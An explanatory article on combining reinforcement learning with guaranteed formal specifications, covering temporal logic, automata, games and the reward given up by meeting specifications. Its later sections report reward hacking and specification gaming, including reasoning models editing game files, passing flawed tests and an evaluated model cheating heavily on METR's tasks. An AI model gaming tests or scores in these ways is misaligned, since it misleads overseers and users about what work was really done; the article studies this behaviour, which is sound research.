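# Reinforcement learning with guaranteed specifications versus unconstrained reward maximisation

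## Specifications, rewards and games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over time it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. In formal synthesis, an older line of work in logic and computer science, an engineer writes a specification, which is a yes-or-no condition on everything the system will ever do. An algorithm then either constructs a controller that meets the condition or establishes that no controller can. Many machines call for both approaches. A delivery robot, for example, must never run into anyone, and its owner also wants it to be quick. Combining the two approaches is hard because the behaviour that earns the most reward may be one that the specification forbids.

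In *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, Chatterjee and Henzinger trace the synthesis problem to the logicians Alonzo Church and Richard Büchi, who posed it independently. Michael Rabin solved it, and Büchi and Lawrence Landweber also solved it with a method closer to game theory. Their method was based on infinite games played on finite graphs, which are now a field of their own. In the textbook *Games on Graphs*, Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues (2023) note that some of the field's models came from neighbouring fields, including reinforcement learning.

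### Two robots on a grid

*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) uses an example small enough to work through by hand. Two robots on a square grid take turns moving one cell up, down, left or right. The designer controls only one robot, which may also stay where it is. The other robot must move on every turn. The two must never be in the same cell.

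A state records everything at a given moment that affects what can happen next. Here, that means the two positions and whose turn it is, so a 4-by-4 grid has 16 × 16 × 2 = 512 states. An action is a move that the current state allows, and a run is the infinite sequence of states that results when play goes on for ever. Real robots stop, but with infinite runs the designer doesn't have to pick an arbitrary end time, and a requirement such as "keep returning to the charger" makes little sense if the run has to end.

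The type of model depends on what the designer assumes about the other robot. If it might do anything, including the worst possible move, the model is a two-player game. The controlled robot (the "system") moves in some states, its opponent (the "environment") moves in the rest, and each move leads to one definite next state. If the other robot instead moves at random with fixed probabilities, say one quarter for each direction when it stands in the open, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Most reinforcement learning assumes an MDP whose probabilities the learner does not know at the start.

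Chatterjee and Henzinger treat two-player games and MDPs as special cases of a stochastic game, which has two players and chance moves. A two-player game is a stochastic game without chance moves, and an MDP is one without an opponent.

### Strategies and what they remember

A strategy, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is a rule that picks the next action based on the history so far. A randomised strategy assigns a probability to each action instead. Strategies differ in how much of the history they use, which matters a good deal when a problem combines rewards with specifications.

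A memoryless strategy uses only the current state. In the grid, for example, a robot could move whenever the other robot is in a neighbouring cell, choosing a cell that does not border on it, and otherwise stay put. A finite-memory strategy keeps a fixed amount of information about the past and updates it at each step. A robot that patrols both ends of a narrow corridor crosses the same middle cell in both directions, so it needs one bit to store which end it visited last. An infinite-memory strategy needs unbounded storage. For example, a robot that stays away from its charger for one move, then two, then three, and so on for ever, needs a counter that grows without limit.

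A winning strategy is one under which every run satisfies the specification, whatever the environment does. The memoryless rule above wins the collision game because a robot with a neighbour can always step clear of it, as a short check of corners and edges confirms. The winning region is the set of states from which a winning strategy exists. Here it contains every state in which the robots occupy different cells, except those in which they are neighbours and the other robot moves next, since that robot could then step into the controlled robot's cell. On the 4-by-4 grid, the winning region contains 432 of the 512 states, the same number that Wen and colleagues got from their solver.

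In the remaining 80 states, the controlled robot has either already collided or cannot prevent a collision. In any game like this one, where the players take turns and nothing is random, one side or the other can force its result from each state, by a theorem of Donald Martin that Chatterjee and Henzinger cite. The theorem holds for a very wide class of winning conditions, not just collision avoidance.

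### Two ways of adding up reward

Wen and colleagues give the controlled robot a reward of 1 for every move that leaves the two robots diagonal to each other, and 0 otherwise. Over an infinite run the plain sum of such rewards can grow without limit, so one needs another way of scoring. The usual choice is the discounted reward,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{k+1}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

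where $R_{k+1}$ is the reward for move $k+1$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks each reward according to how late it arrives. The alternative is the long-run average reward,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i\Big],$$

the expected reward per move over an ever longer stretch of $T$ moves. (The limit inferior is there for strategies whose average keeps swinging up and down; it takes the lowest level to which the average keeps returning.)

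With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that earns 1 on every move forever scores 10, and a robot that earns nothing for three moves and 1 on every move after that scores 7.29. Under the average criterion both score 1, as does a robot that idles for a million moves before it starts, because rewards over any finite stretch, however long, don't affect the average. Discounting instead gives little weight to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, everything after the fiftieth move accounts for about half a per cent of the score available.

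For tasks that continue without a reset, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, argue for maximising average reward rather than discounted reward. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ towards 1 makes a discounted learner more far-sighted, but learning then becomes slow and can become unstable. However, convergence proofs for average-reward learning typically require that the agent can get from any state to any other under some strategy, and a collision that permanently disables a robot violates that requirement.

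The phrase "the reward of a strategy" also needs a definition if the other robot can behave in different ways, because one strategy then produces many runs with different scores. If the other robot's moves have probabilities, the reward can be the expected score, as in most reinforcement learning. Without probabilities, it can be the worst score, which is what Wen and colleagues use. Neither definition accounts for collisions unless someone assigns them a numerical value.

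### Requirements as formulas

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a common language for writing specifications down. It starts from labels, simple facts that are true or false in a state: *crash* (the robots share a cell), *goal* (the controlled robot is in a certain target cell), *charger* (it is in the charging cell). Formulas combine labels with "not", "and" and "or", and with two operators about time, "next" and "until". From these one can define F, "eventually", and G, "always". Three formulas go a long way:

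- G ¬*crash*: the robots never collide.
- F *goal*: the controlled robot reaches the target cell at some point.
- G F *charger*: it visits the charging cell infinitely often.

The nested formula requires that at every moment, another visit to the charger still lies ahead. It sets no deadline, so the gaps between visits can be a million moves long, or get longer every time.

G ¬*crash* is a safety specification, which requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every run that violates a safety specification has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. F *goal* and G F *charger* are liveness specifications, which require that something good eventually happens or keeps happening. Any finite sequence of events has some continuation that satisfies a liveness specification. An observer can therefore detect a collision when it happens, but can never conclude that the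 robot has failed to return to the charger, because it might return on the next move. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why liveness is much harder than safety to enforce on a running system.

Liveness is defined over sequences of labels, regardless of which moves the grid permits. If the robot drives through a one-way door that cuts it off from the charger, it can no longer satisfy G F *charger*, even though the formula is still a liveness specification. A robot with a liveness goal therefore also has a safety obligation to avoid states from which it cannot reach the goal.

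### From formulas to automata

A formula describes a whole infinite run, but a strategy has to act on what has happened so far. An automaton lets the strategy track the formula during the run. It is a machine with finitely many states that reads the run's labels one at a time and changes state as it reads.

Suppose the robot must visit both the left and the right corner of the bottom row infinitely often. An automaton with two states, "left due" and "right due", can track which corner the robot must visit next. It begins in "left due", changes to "right due" when the robot is in the left corner, and changes back when the robot is in the right corner. The robot meets the requirement exactly when the automaton changes back infinitely often.

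An acceptance condition defines which infinite sequences of automaton states count as success. A Büchi condition marks some states or transitions as accepting and requires the run to pass through them infinitely often. In the patrol example, the change back to "left due" is the accepting transition.

A parity condition gives each state a whole number, its priority, and a run succeeds if the highest priority it meets infinitely often is even. Using only priorities 1 and 2 gives the Büchi condition. Doyen and Guha (2026) note in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* that parity conditions with more priorities can express every omega-regular specification.

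A condition on infinite runs is omega-regular if a finite automaton can check it. Omega-regular conditions include everything expressible in LTL and some others.

The next step is to combine the grid and the automaton into a product, which runs them side by side. Each state of the product pairs a grid state with an automaton state, so the patrol task on the 4-by-4 grid has 512 × 2 = 1,024 states. Success now depends on which pairs recur, and the current pair contains everything about the past that is relevant to the specification. Kazemi and colleagues build the same product for MDPs. A memoryless strategy on the product becomes a finite-memory strategy on the original grid, with the automaton's state as its memory. For an omega-regular specification taken alone, such strategies are enough to win wherever winning is possible, both in turn-based games and in MDPs.

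Finding them can still take a lot of computation. No known algorithm solves every parity game in polynomial time, even without chance moves, though Doyen and Guha cite algorithms whose running time is fairly close to polynomial.

### How strong a promise

The claim that a method "satisfies the specification" can mean different things. Sure satisfaction means that the specification holds on every possible run, however unlikely. Almost-sure satisfaction means that it holds with probability one, which still allows for runs that violate it. Doyen and Guha explain the difference with a network that loses each message with probability $p$. A sender who keeps resending fails $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, so delivery is almost sure. It is not sure, because every message could still be lost. Likewise, if the robot keeps trying to cross a slippery tile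 in front of the charger, it will almost surely reach the charger, but not surely. Requiring sure satisfaction means treating chance as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome.

Sure and almost-sure satisfaction coincide for safety specifications. A collision happens after finitely many moves, and each chance outcome along the way has positive probability. So if any possible run under a strategy contains a collision, the probability of colliding is above zero, and the strategy fails the almost-sure test too. The two also coincide in turn-based games without randomness, as Chatterjee and Henzinger observe. The distinction matters when liveness and randomness are both present, as is normal for a robot that has to reach a destination.

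A constraint in expectation is much weaker. It caps the average amount of violation over many runs, for instance at 0.01 collisions per run. A robot meets that cap if it collides once in every hundred runs, or fifty times in a single run out of five thousand. Only a cap of zero ensures that the probability of a collision is zero, because the number of collisions in a run is never negative.

Designers can also combine guarantees, for example by requiring that the robot surely never collides and almost surely keeps reaching the charger. Doyen and Guha study combinations of a sure parity condition and an almost-sure one. Some of these require infinite memory even in an MDP, where there is no opponent. When no strategy satisfies the specification with probability one, a designer can instead maximise reward among the strategies that satisfy it with the highest achievable probability. Kazemi and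 colleagues formulate their problem this way.

Write $J(\sigma)$ for the reward of a strategy $\sigma$, by whichever of the formulas above, $\Sigma$ for the set of all strategies and $\Sigma_{\text{win}}$ for the winning ones. Reinforcement learning with a guaranteed specification looks for the quantity on the left, and unconstrained reward maximisation for the one on the right:

$$\sup_{\sigma \in \Sigma_{\text{win}}} J(\sigma) \;\le\; \sup_{\sigma \in \Sigma} J(\sigma).$$

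The inequality holds because the winning strategies are a subset of all strategies. The supremum, or least upper bound, replaces a maximum because there may be no best winning strategy.

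## How the highest reward can lie outside the specification

Requiring a specification can never raise the highest achievable reward, but it can leave it unchanged. This is true from many starting positions in Wen and colleagues' collision game. Once the controlled robot is diagonal to the other robot, it can return to a diagonal position after any move the other makes, either by following it or by stepping sideways. It never collides and still collects the reward for a diagonal position on every move, for a discounted total of 10. The strategy their program learned also scores 10 from these positions.

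Reward and specification conflict when no winning strategy earns the highest reward available. This can happen because a forbidden action yields more reward than the permitted ones, because accepting a small chance of violation raises the average reward, or because postponing a goal that the specification requires increases the reward. These cases are worth distinguishing because the designer gives up something different in each, and in the last there may be no best winning strategy.

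### A forbidden action that pays more

Suppose a warehouse robot can reach the loading bay by a lane meant for robots, which earns it 8 per trip, or by a shortcut through an area where people work, which earns 10 because it is quicker. The specification is that the robot never enters the area where people work. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the shortcut scores 100 and always taking the robot lane scores 80. Taking the shortcut on the first trip and the robot lane on every later trip raises the score from 80 to 82.

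The reward correctly measures speed, as the owner intends, and the shortcut really is faster. The specification exists because the owner also cares about things other than speed. By insisting on it, the designer gives up 20 points but gets a definite best winning strategy, which is to take the robot lane every time and needs no memory.

Forbidden actions are not always easy to recognise. In the grid game, stopping next to the other robot is not a collision, but it leaves the winning region, so no winning strategy can include it. If the designer gave a large enough bonus for stopping there, the reward would conflict with G ¬*crash* even if collisions earned nothing. Finding all the forbidden actions requires solving the game, because the formula doesn't list them.

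### A gamble that pays on average

The robot can now choose between a safe route, which gives a reward of 8, and a risky route, which gives 12 if the robot doesn't crash and −8 if it does. It crashes on the risky route one time in ten, so that route's expected reward is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 8 = 10. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore takes the risky route, even though the reward includes a penalty for crashing.

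The specification is that the robot never crashes. Runs that crash receive the lowest reward of all, whereas taking the shortcut through the people's area increases the reward. Nine runs in ten satisfy the specification, and the extra reward comes from accepting the risk of a crash. This makes the violation easy to miss in testing. An engineer who watches five trips has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of seeing no crash. If someone repairs the robot after each crash and it keeps to the risky route, it will more likely than not have crashed by its seventh trip.

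This conflict exists only under some ways of scoring a strategy. Under the worst-case score that Wen and colleagues use, the risky route is worth −8 and the safe route 8, so the safe route has both the guarantee and the higher reward. The risky route is preferable only to an agent that maximises average reward, as most reinforcement learning agents do.

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the robot must patrol the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D, indefinitely. An electrical wire hangs across the passage between A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going from A through D and C to B and then back the same way. Or it can try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise lets it walk round the four rooms in a loop. It receives a reward for every completed round.

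A rough calculation shows why attempting the repair earns more reward on average. If all passages take equally long, a round takes six passages by the long route and four once the wire is out of the way. A robot that always takes the long route completes 1/6 of a round per passage, or about 0.17. A robot that attempts the repair has a one in five chance of never patrolling again, so it completes 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 on average, leaving aside the time for the repair itself. Hahn and colleagues reach the same conclusion for discounted reward. When they then wrote the patrol down as a specification that takes precedence over the reward, their program learned a strategy that avoided the wire.

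### A goal worth postponing

The most awkward conflict between reward and specification arises when every action is allowed and every outcome is certain. In a game adapted from Wen and colleagues, a robot starts in state $s_0$. At each step it can stay there or move to state $s_1$, and either choice gives a reward of 10. Once in $s_1$, it receives 0 at every step and cannot return to $s_0$. The specification, F $s_1$, requires the robot to reach $s_1$ at some point.

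The only thing to decide is when to leave. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that leaves at step $n$ collects 10 on each of the first $n$ steps, which adds up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} 10 \cdot 0.9^{k} \;=\; 100\,(1 - 0.9^{n}).$$

| Step at which the robot leaves | Discounted reward | Reaches $s_1$? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | yes |
| 2 | 19 | yes |
| 10 | 65.1 | yes |
| 50 | 99.5 | yes |
| never | 100 | no |

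Waiting one step longer always helps. Take any winning strategy $\sigma$, however much memory it uses and whether or not it randomises. Build a new strategy $\sigma'$ that stays for one step and then does whatever $\sigma$ would have done from the start. It reaches $s_1$ too, one step later, so it also wins. Its reward is

$$J(\sigma') = 10 + 0.9\,J(\sigma),$$

which is higher than $J(\sigma)$ by $10 - 0.1\,J(\sigma)$. That difference is positive as long as $J(\sigma)$ is below 100. And every winning strategy does score below 100, because on every run it forgoes 10 points per step from some step onwards. So for every winning strategy there is a better one, and no winning strategy is optimal. The rewards still come as close to 100 as anyone could want: a robot that leaves at step 44 is within 1 point of it, and one that leaves at step 88 is within 0.01.

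Wen and colleagues correctly use their game to show that no memoryless or finite-memory strategy is optimal among the winning ones. They add that optimal winning strategies therefore need infinite memory. This is misleading because it suggests that infinite memory would be enough, when the argument above also applies to strategies with infinite memory.

Hahn and colleagues state the stronger result for a closely related problem. An agent writes an endless sequence of letters, earns 1 for every *a* and 0 for every *b*, and must write infinitely many *b*s. The highest discounted reward, $1/(1-\gamma)$, goes to an agent that writes nothing but *a*. The first *b* costs part of that reward whenever it comes, so no strategy with finite or infinite memory attains the value while satisfying the specification. (Infinite memory does help in some average-reward versions, where ever rarer visits to the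 goal cost nothing in the long run.)

Randomising doesn't reach the highest reward either, although it saves memory. A robot that leaves at step 50 has to count to 50, but one that leaves with probability $p$ at each step needs no counter. Its expected reward is $10/(0.1 + 0.9p)$, which is about 91.7 for $p = 0.01$ and 99.1 for $p = 0.001$. However, the guarantee weakens from sure to almost sure, since the robot could in principle stay every time.

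Postponement is hard to stop because the robot can still reach $s_1$ after each time it stays, so the designer cannot prevent it by removing an action. When the MDP is known, Hahn and colleagues first delete every action that lowers the chance of satisfying the specification, then maximise reward over the actions that remain. In the letter-writing problem, the first step deletes nothing and the second produces a strategy that writes *a* for ever, which violates the specification. They therefore have the agent follow the high-reward strategy for a long time, then switch to one that pursues the goal.

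In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the reward rose with the permitted delay. On a 3-by-3 grid, they required the controlled robot to avoid collisions and to keep returning to either of two corner cells, with a limit on the number of moves between visits. Raising the limit from 4 to 10 increased the highest reward their program learned to earn from 8.09 to 9.46, out of a possible 10. Raising it again to 20 added less, bringing the reward to 9.86.

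### The price of the specification

The price of the specification is the best reward available without it, minus the best reward that winning strategies can approach:

$$\text{price} \;=\; \sup_{\sigma \in \Sigma} J(\sigma) \;-\; \sup_{\sigma \in \Sigma_{\text{win}}} J(\sigma) \;\ge\; 0.$$

| Example | Best reward overall | Best that winning strategies approach | Price | Is there a best winning strategy? |
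|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid game, robot can step diagonal at once | 10 | 10 | 0 | yes |
| Shortcut through the people's area | 100 | 80 | 20 | yes |
| Risky route, one trip | 10 | 8 | 2 | yes |
| Two-state game | 100 | 100 | 0 | no |

A positive price always means that there is a conflict, but a price of zero can occur with or without one. Although the price is zero in both the grid game and the two-state game, the robot can earn the full reward while satisfying the specification only in the grid game. The two difficulties can also occur together. If the robot in $s_0$ could earn 12 a step by some forbidden action, the price would be 20 and there would still be no best winning strategy.

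In the two-state game, winning strategies can come as close to the highest reward as the designer likes. But the designer still has to choose how large a shortfall to accept, and the reward is a poor guide to that choice. A robot that leaves at step 500 scores only about half a point more than one that leaves at step 50, but whoever is waiting for it waits ten times as long.

With a deadline, a best winning strategy exists. "Reach $s_1$ within 10 steps" is a safety specification, because any violation is evident after the tenth step. The robot's best winning strategy is to leave at step 10, which gives up a reward of 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 34.9. With a deadline of 50 steps, the loss falls to about 0.5. The designer can make the loss as small as they like by allowing more time, but no fixed deadline reduces it to zero.

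A slight change to the model can also sharply change how much reward must be given up to satisfy the specification. Suppose each time the robot stays in $s_0$, it still earns 10, but there is a 1% chance that the way to $s_1$ closes for good. The highest reward without the specification is still 100. But staying even once now carries a chance of never reaching $s_1$, so the only winning strategy, under either sure or almost-sure satisfaction, is to leave at the first step and collect 10. The reward given up rises from 0 to 90. A one-in-a-million chance of closure would have the same effect, because delay is safe only if $s_1$ is certain to stay reachable.

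### When nobody wrote the rule down

In all of these examples the designer has written down both the specification and the reward, so anyone with a model of the environment can work out whether they conflict and how much reward the agent gives up by meeting the specification. Reward hacking is different because the designer writes down only a reward that stands in for an intention, and the agent finds a way to earn the reward while defeating the intention.

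OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent earned reward for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle through three of them repeatedly without ever finishing the race. Google DeepMind (2020) explains that the intended goal was to finish as quickly as possible, but the reward for hitting targets made going in circles the optimal strategy. On that account, the fault lay in the reward the designers had chosen, not in the agent's learning.

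No written rule required the boat to finish. Hahn and colleagues suggest making the reward subject to a specification that the boat eventually ends the race. This would be an improvement, but it would also make the boat race very similar to the two-state game. If the race had no time limit, the boat could circle for ten thousand laps before crossing the line and still satisfy the specification, which doesn't require it to finish as quickly as possible.

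Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed what they describe as the first formal definition. Let $\mathcal{R}_1$ be the true reward and $\mathcal{R}_2$ the proxy, the reward that the agent actually receives. $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the expected discounted sums of each under a strategy $\pi$. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set $\Pi$ of strategies, if $\Pi$ contains two strategies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

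$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Changing from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In the boat race, $\pi'$ finishes the course and $\pi$ goes in circles. If no such strategies exist, the pair of rewards is unhackable, and an agent that raises its proxy reward never lowers its true reward.

Their main theorem shows how rarely this happens. Suppose $\Pi$ contains all memoryless strategies, including randomised ones. Then two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all strategies in the same order, or if one of them gives every strategy the same score. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second possibility.) A proxy that leaves out some consideration, and so orders even a few strategies differently, is hackable.

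The proof uses the fact that $J$ is linear in how often a strategy does things. Write $\mathcal{F}^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the expected discounted number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mathcal{R}(s,a)\,\mathcal{F}^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Each strategy is thus a point in a space with one coordinate per state and action, and each reward defines a direction of increase in that space. If the proxy and the true reward increase in different directions, some small step increases one and decreases the other. The agent can always take such a step, because randomised strategies let it adjust its action probabilities by any small amount. The argument still holds when restricted to strategies whose reward is within a fixed distance of the maximum, or to nearly deterministic strategies, since both sets leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

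Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of strategies, such as all the deterministic memoryless ones, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. For example, an owner who values three rooms equally can safely reward a robot for cleaning two of them, but not for cleaning only one.

How worrying the theorem is depends on how seriously one takes its strict definition of hackability. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of strategies in the opposite order to the true reward, even if no learner would ever find either strategy. The definition is also symmetric, so it includes behaviour that earns little proxy reward but a lot of true reward. Skalse and colleagues concede that this case is much less of a concern, because an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress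 that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition closer to practice, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base strategy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the strategy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base strategy. Among ordinary players, hitting targets might well correlate with good racing, but the boat that maximises hits races worse than they do. A proxy that is slightly wrong but still leads to an improvement is not hackable under this definition, though it would be under the one proposed by Skalse and colleagues.

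Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting either the set of strategies or the optimisation. A guaranteed specification limits the set of strategies, so it rules out every hack that violates it, but it doesn't make the proxy safe among the remaining strategies. If the designer enforces a safety specification by deleting actions from an MDP, the theorem also applies to the smaller MDP that results. The proxy is still hackable unless it ranks the remaining strategies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards has become constant.

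### Rules in the prompt

Much of the recent evidence on agents that score well in unintended ways comes from experiments on reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. These experiments contain no formal specification, and the closest equivalent is a sentence in the model's instructions that an experimenter can include or leave out.

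*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes two board-game demonstrations from 2025 as toy settings. In one, by Bondarenko and colleagues, models had to beat a stronger chess engine, and some tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay it. The other, Malmqvist's *Winning at All Cost* (2025), used tic-tac-toe. The model could make a move, leave the game, or edit the files that held the board, the game's code and the opponent. Edits made up 37.1% of the actions of OpenAI's o3-mini, 27.5% for DeepSeek's r1 and 17.5% for OpenAI's o1. The ordinary rules of tic-tac-toe don't cover files, so the objection to editing them rests on what anyone who proposes a game takes for granted.

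The rates behind these averages varied widely with the prompt. With the prompt that Malmqvist labels "blank", none of the three models edited anything. With "creative", 63% of o1's actions were edits. With "no_lose", only 3% were edits, and in 55% of its actions o1 left the game, which is one way to avoid losing. A single percentage for how often a model cheats therefore means little unless one knows the prompt.

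Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran broader tests in eight settings. They count a behaviour as specification gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. In one setting, the model has to write code that passes a series of tests, but one test accepts only a wrong answer, so a correct program cannot pass them all. In another, it has to meet a sales quota, but there are too few valid sales to reach it. In a third, it has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty and the grading program checks only the format of the answers. Every model tested exploited the evaluation at least some of the time in most settings.

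They also compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of gaming was higher after training in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. Averaged over models, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. This fits the idea that models learn to game tasks during training, which often involves coding. But some of the increase may be due to greater ability, because the models without this training sometimes made too little progress in the more complicated settings to cheat.

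In their most useful experiment on how rewards relate to specifications, they added an instruction to the prompt that named the exploit and told the model not to use it. Gaming became less frequent in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was low to begin with. It dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but changed much less in the coding settings. So the missing rule was a large part of the problem for some of these models, while others, or the same models on other tasks, broke a rule stated in the prompt. Unlike an enforced specification, an instruction in a prompt leaves the forbidden action available.

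Even this partial success probably overstates how well written instructions work, because the experimenters knew exactly which exploit to forbid. As Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out, someone who deploys a model usually won't. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A more general instruction worked well in the summarising task. When the prompt told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok, where it was 7%.

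In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent set-up. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

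The upper figure is unreliable. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are 16 hours or longer, so there is almost no data to support an estimate of 270 hours. The lower figure follows METR's usual practice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that METR counts a run as a failure if the model breaks rules or exploits loopholes, whether the rules are written or implicit.

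Measuring how much a specification against cheating reduces performance requires comparing the best unconstrained strategy with the best one that follows the rule. The gap between the two figures doesn't show this, because METR let the model do as it liked and then disqualified the runs that cheated. On some of those tasks the model might have succeeded honestly if cheating had been impossible, and in that case 11.3 hours underestimates what it can do within the rules.

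## Writing the specification into the reward

The simplest way to make a reward-maximising agent satisfy a specification is to pay it for doing so. In the two-state game, where a robot earns 10 per step until it moves to $s_1$, the designer could add a bonus $B$ that the robot receives on its first step in $s_1$. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that leaves at step $n$ then scores

$$100\,(1 - 0.9^{n}) + 0.9^{n} B \;=\; 100 + 0.9^{n}\,(B - 100).$$

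If $B$ is above 100, the last term is positive and shrinks as the robot waits, so the robot scores highest by leaving at the first step. If $B$ is below 100, the term is negative and the robot scores highest by never leaving. At exactly 100, every choice scores the same. No value of $B$ makes the robot prefer to leave at a time in between, such as after twenty steps, so the designer can't use $B$ to balance reward against delay.

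The bonus $B$ changes the robot's best behaviour only if it outweighs everything the robot gives up by leaving, which is $10/(1-\gamma)$. This is 100 at a discount factor of 0.9, 1,000 at 0.99 and 10,000 at 0.999, so a bonus of 99 has no effect at any of them, even though it is almost ten times the robot's reward per step. A designer who raises the discount factor to make the agent more far-sighted, but forgets to raise the bonus, can turn a robot that leaves at once into one that never leaves. Under the average criterion, no single bonus is large enough, because a one-time reward vanishes from a long-run average. A robot that stays averages 10 per step, and one that leaves averages 0 whatever $B$ is.

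Penalties have thresholds too, and these depend on probabilities. Take the choice between a safe route worth 8 and a risky route worth 12 unless the robot crashes. If it crashes with probability $p$ and then receives $x$, the risky route is worth $12(1-p) + px$, which falls below 8 only when

$$x \;<\; 12 - \frac{4}{p}.$$

With one crash in ten trips, the designer has to set the reward for crashing below −28. With one in a hundred it has to be below −388, and with one in a thousand below −3,988. The rarer the crash, the larger the penalty has to be, and no finite penalty works for every $p$. Someone who knows $p$ can calculate a sufficient penalty, but an engineer who turns to reinforcement learning usually does so because nobody knows the probabilities. (Some methods adjust the penalty during training instead of fixing it beforehand.)

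### From a formula to a reward

A reward for reaching $s_1$ works for F $s_1$, but many specifications are never finished, such as one that requires a robot to keep returning to its charger forever. In the general construction, the designer therefore translates the formula into an automaton, runs the automaton alongside the environment as a product, and rewards the agent when the automaton takes an accepting transition. The robot that patrols two corners, for example, receives a reward each time it completes a round.

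The first step is more complicated for formulas such as F G *docked*, which requires that the robot stays docked for ever from some point on. No deterministic Büchi automaton can check this formula, because it would have to recognise the moment after which the robot never leaves again, and that depends on the future. A nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states, can guess the moment, but an agent that has to act now can't use a guess whose correctness depends on what happens later.

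Most recent work uses a compromise, the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. It has an initial part with no accepting transitions and a final part in which every next state is determined. All nondeterministic choices happen before or during the jump from the first part to the second. In the product, the jump becomes an extra action for the agent. By taking it, the robot commits to staying docked. If it later leaves the dock, the automaton goes to a dead end and the run fails. The jump has no deadline, so the robot loses nothing by waiting until it is safely docked.

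None of this requires knowing the environment's probabilities, because a program can update the automaton's state from the labels as the agent moves. Most of the experiments below use Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the reward still to come for each pair of state and action, and corrects the relevant entry after each move.

The choice of automaton can affect learning considerably, even between automata that accept exactly the same runs. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021), which describes a program for testing such reward schemes, compares two automata for the formula (F G *x*) ∨ (G F *y*), which requires that either *x* holds for ever from some point on or *y* keeps recurring. The environment had 108 decision points in two long chains, and chance decided which chain the agent entered. In one chain the agent saw *x* many times and after that only *y*, and in the other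 the order was reversed. One automaton made it easy to commit to "*x* for ever" too early. After 2,000 training episodes, learning with that automaton mostly produced strategies that satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, while learning with the other reliably produced strategies that satisfied it with probability 1.

### Why counting successes misleads

An intuitive approach is to give a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and discount as usual. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used an early version of this in 2014, with Rabin automata, whose acceptance condition lists both events that must recur for ever and events that must eventually stop. Hahn's group later showed that the strategy with the highest reward under the 2014 scheme is not always the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

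*Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, gives a small example of the problem. With probability 0.9, one strategy passes an accepting transition at every step. The other is certain to pass one at every second step, so it is better because it satisfies the specification with probability 1. But with a discount factor of 0.9, counting accepting transitions gives the first strategy a score of 9 and the second about 5. At 0.99 the scores are 90 and about 50, so moving the discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help. The count depends on how often accepting transitions occur, but a Büchi condition requires only that they never stop occurring.

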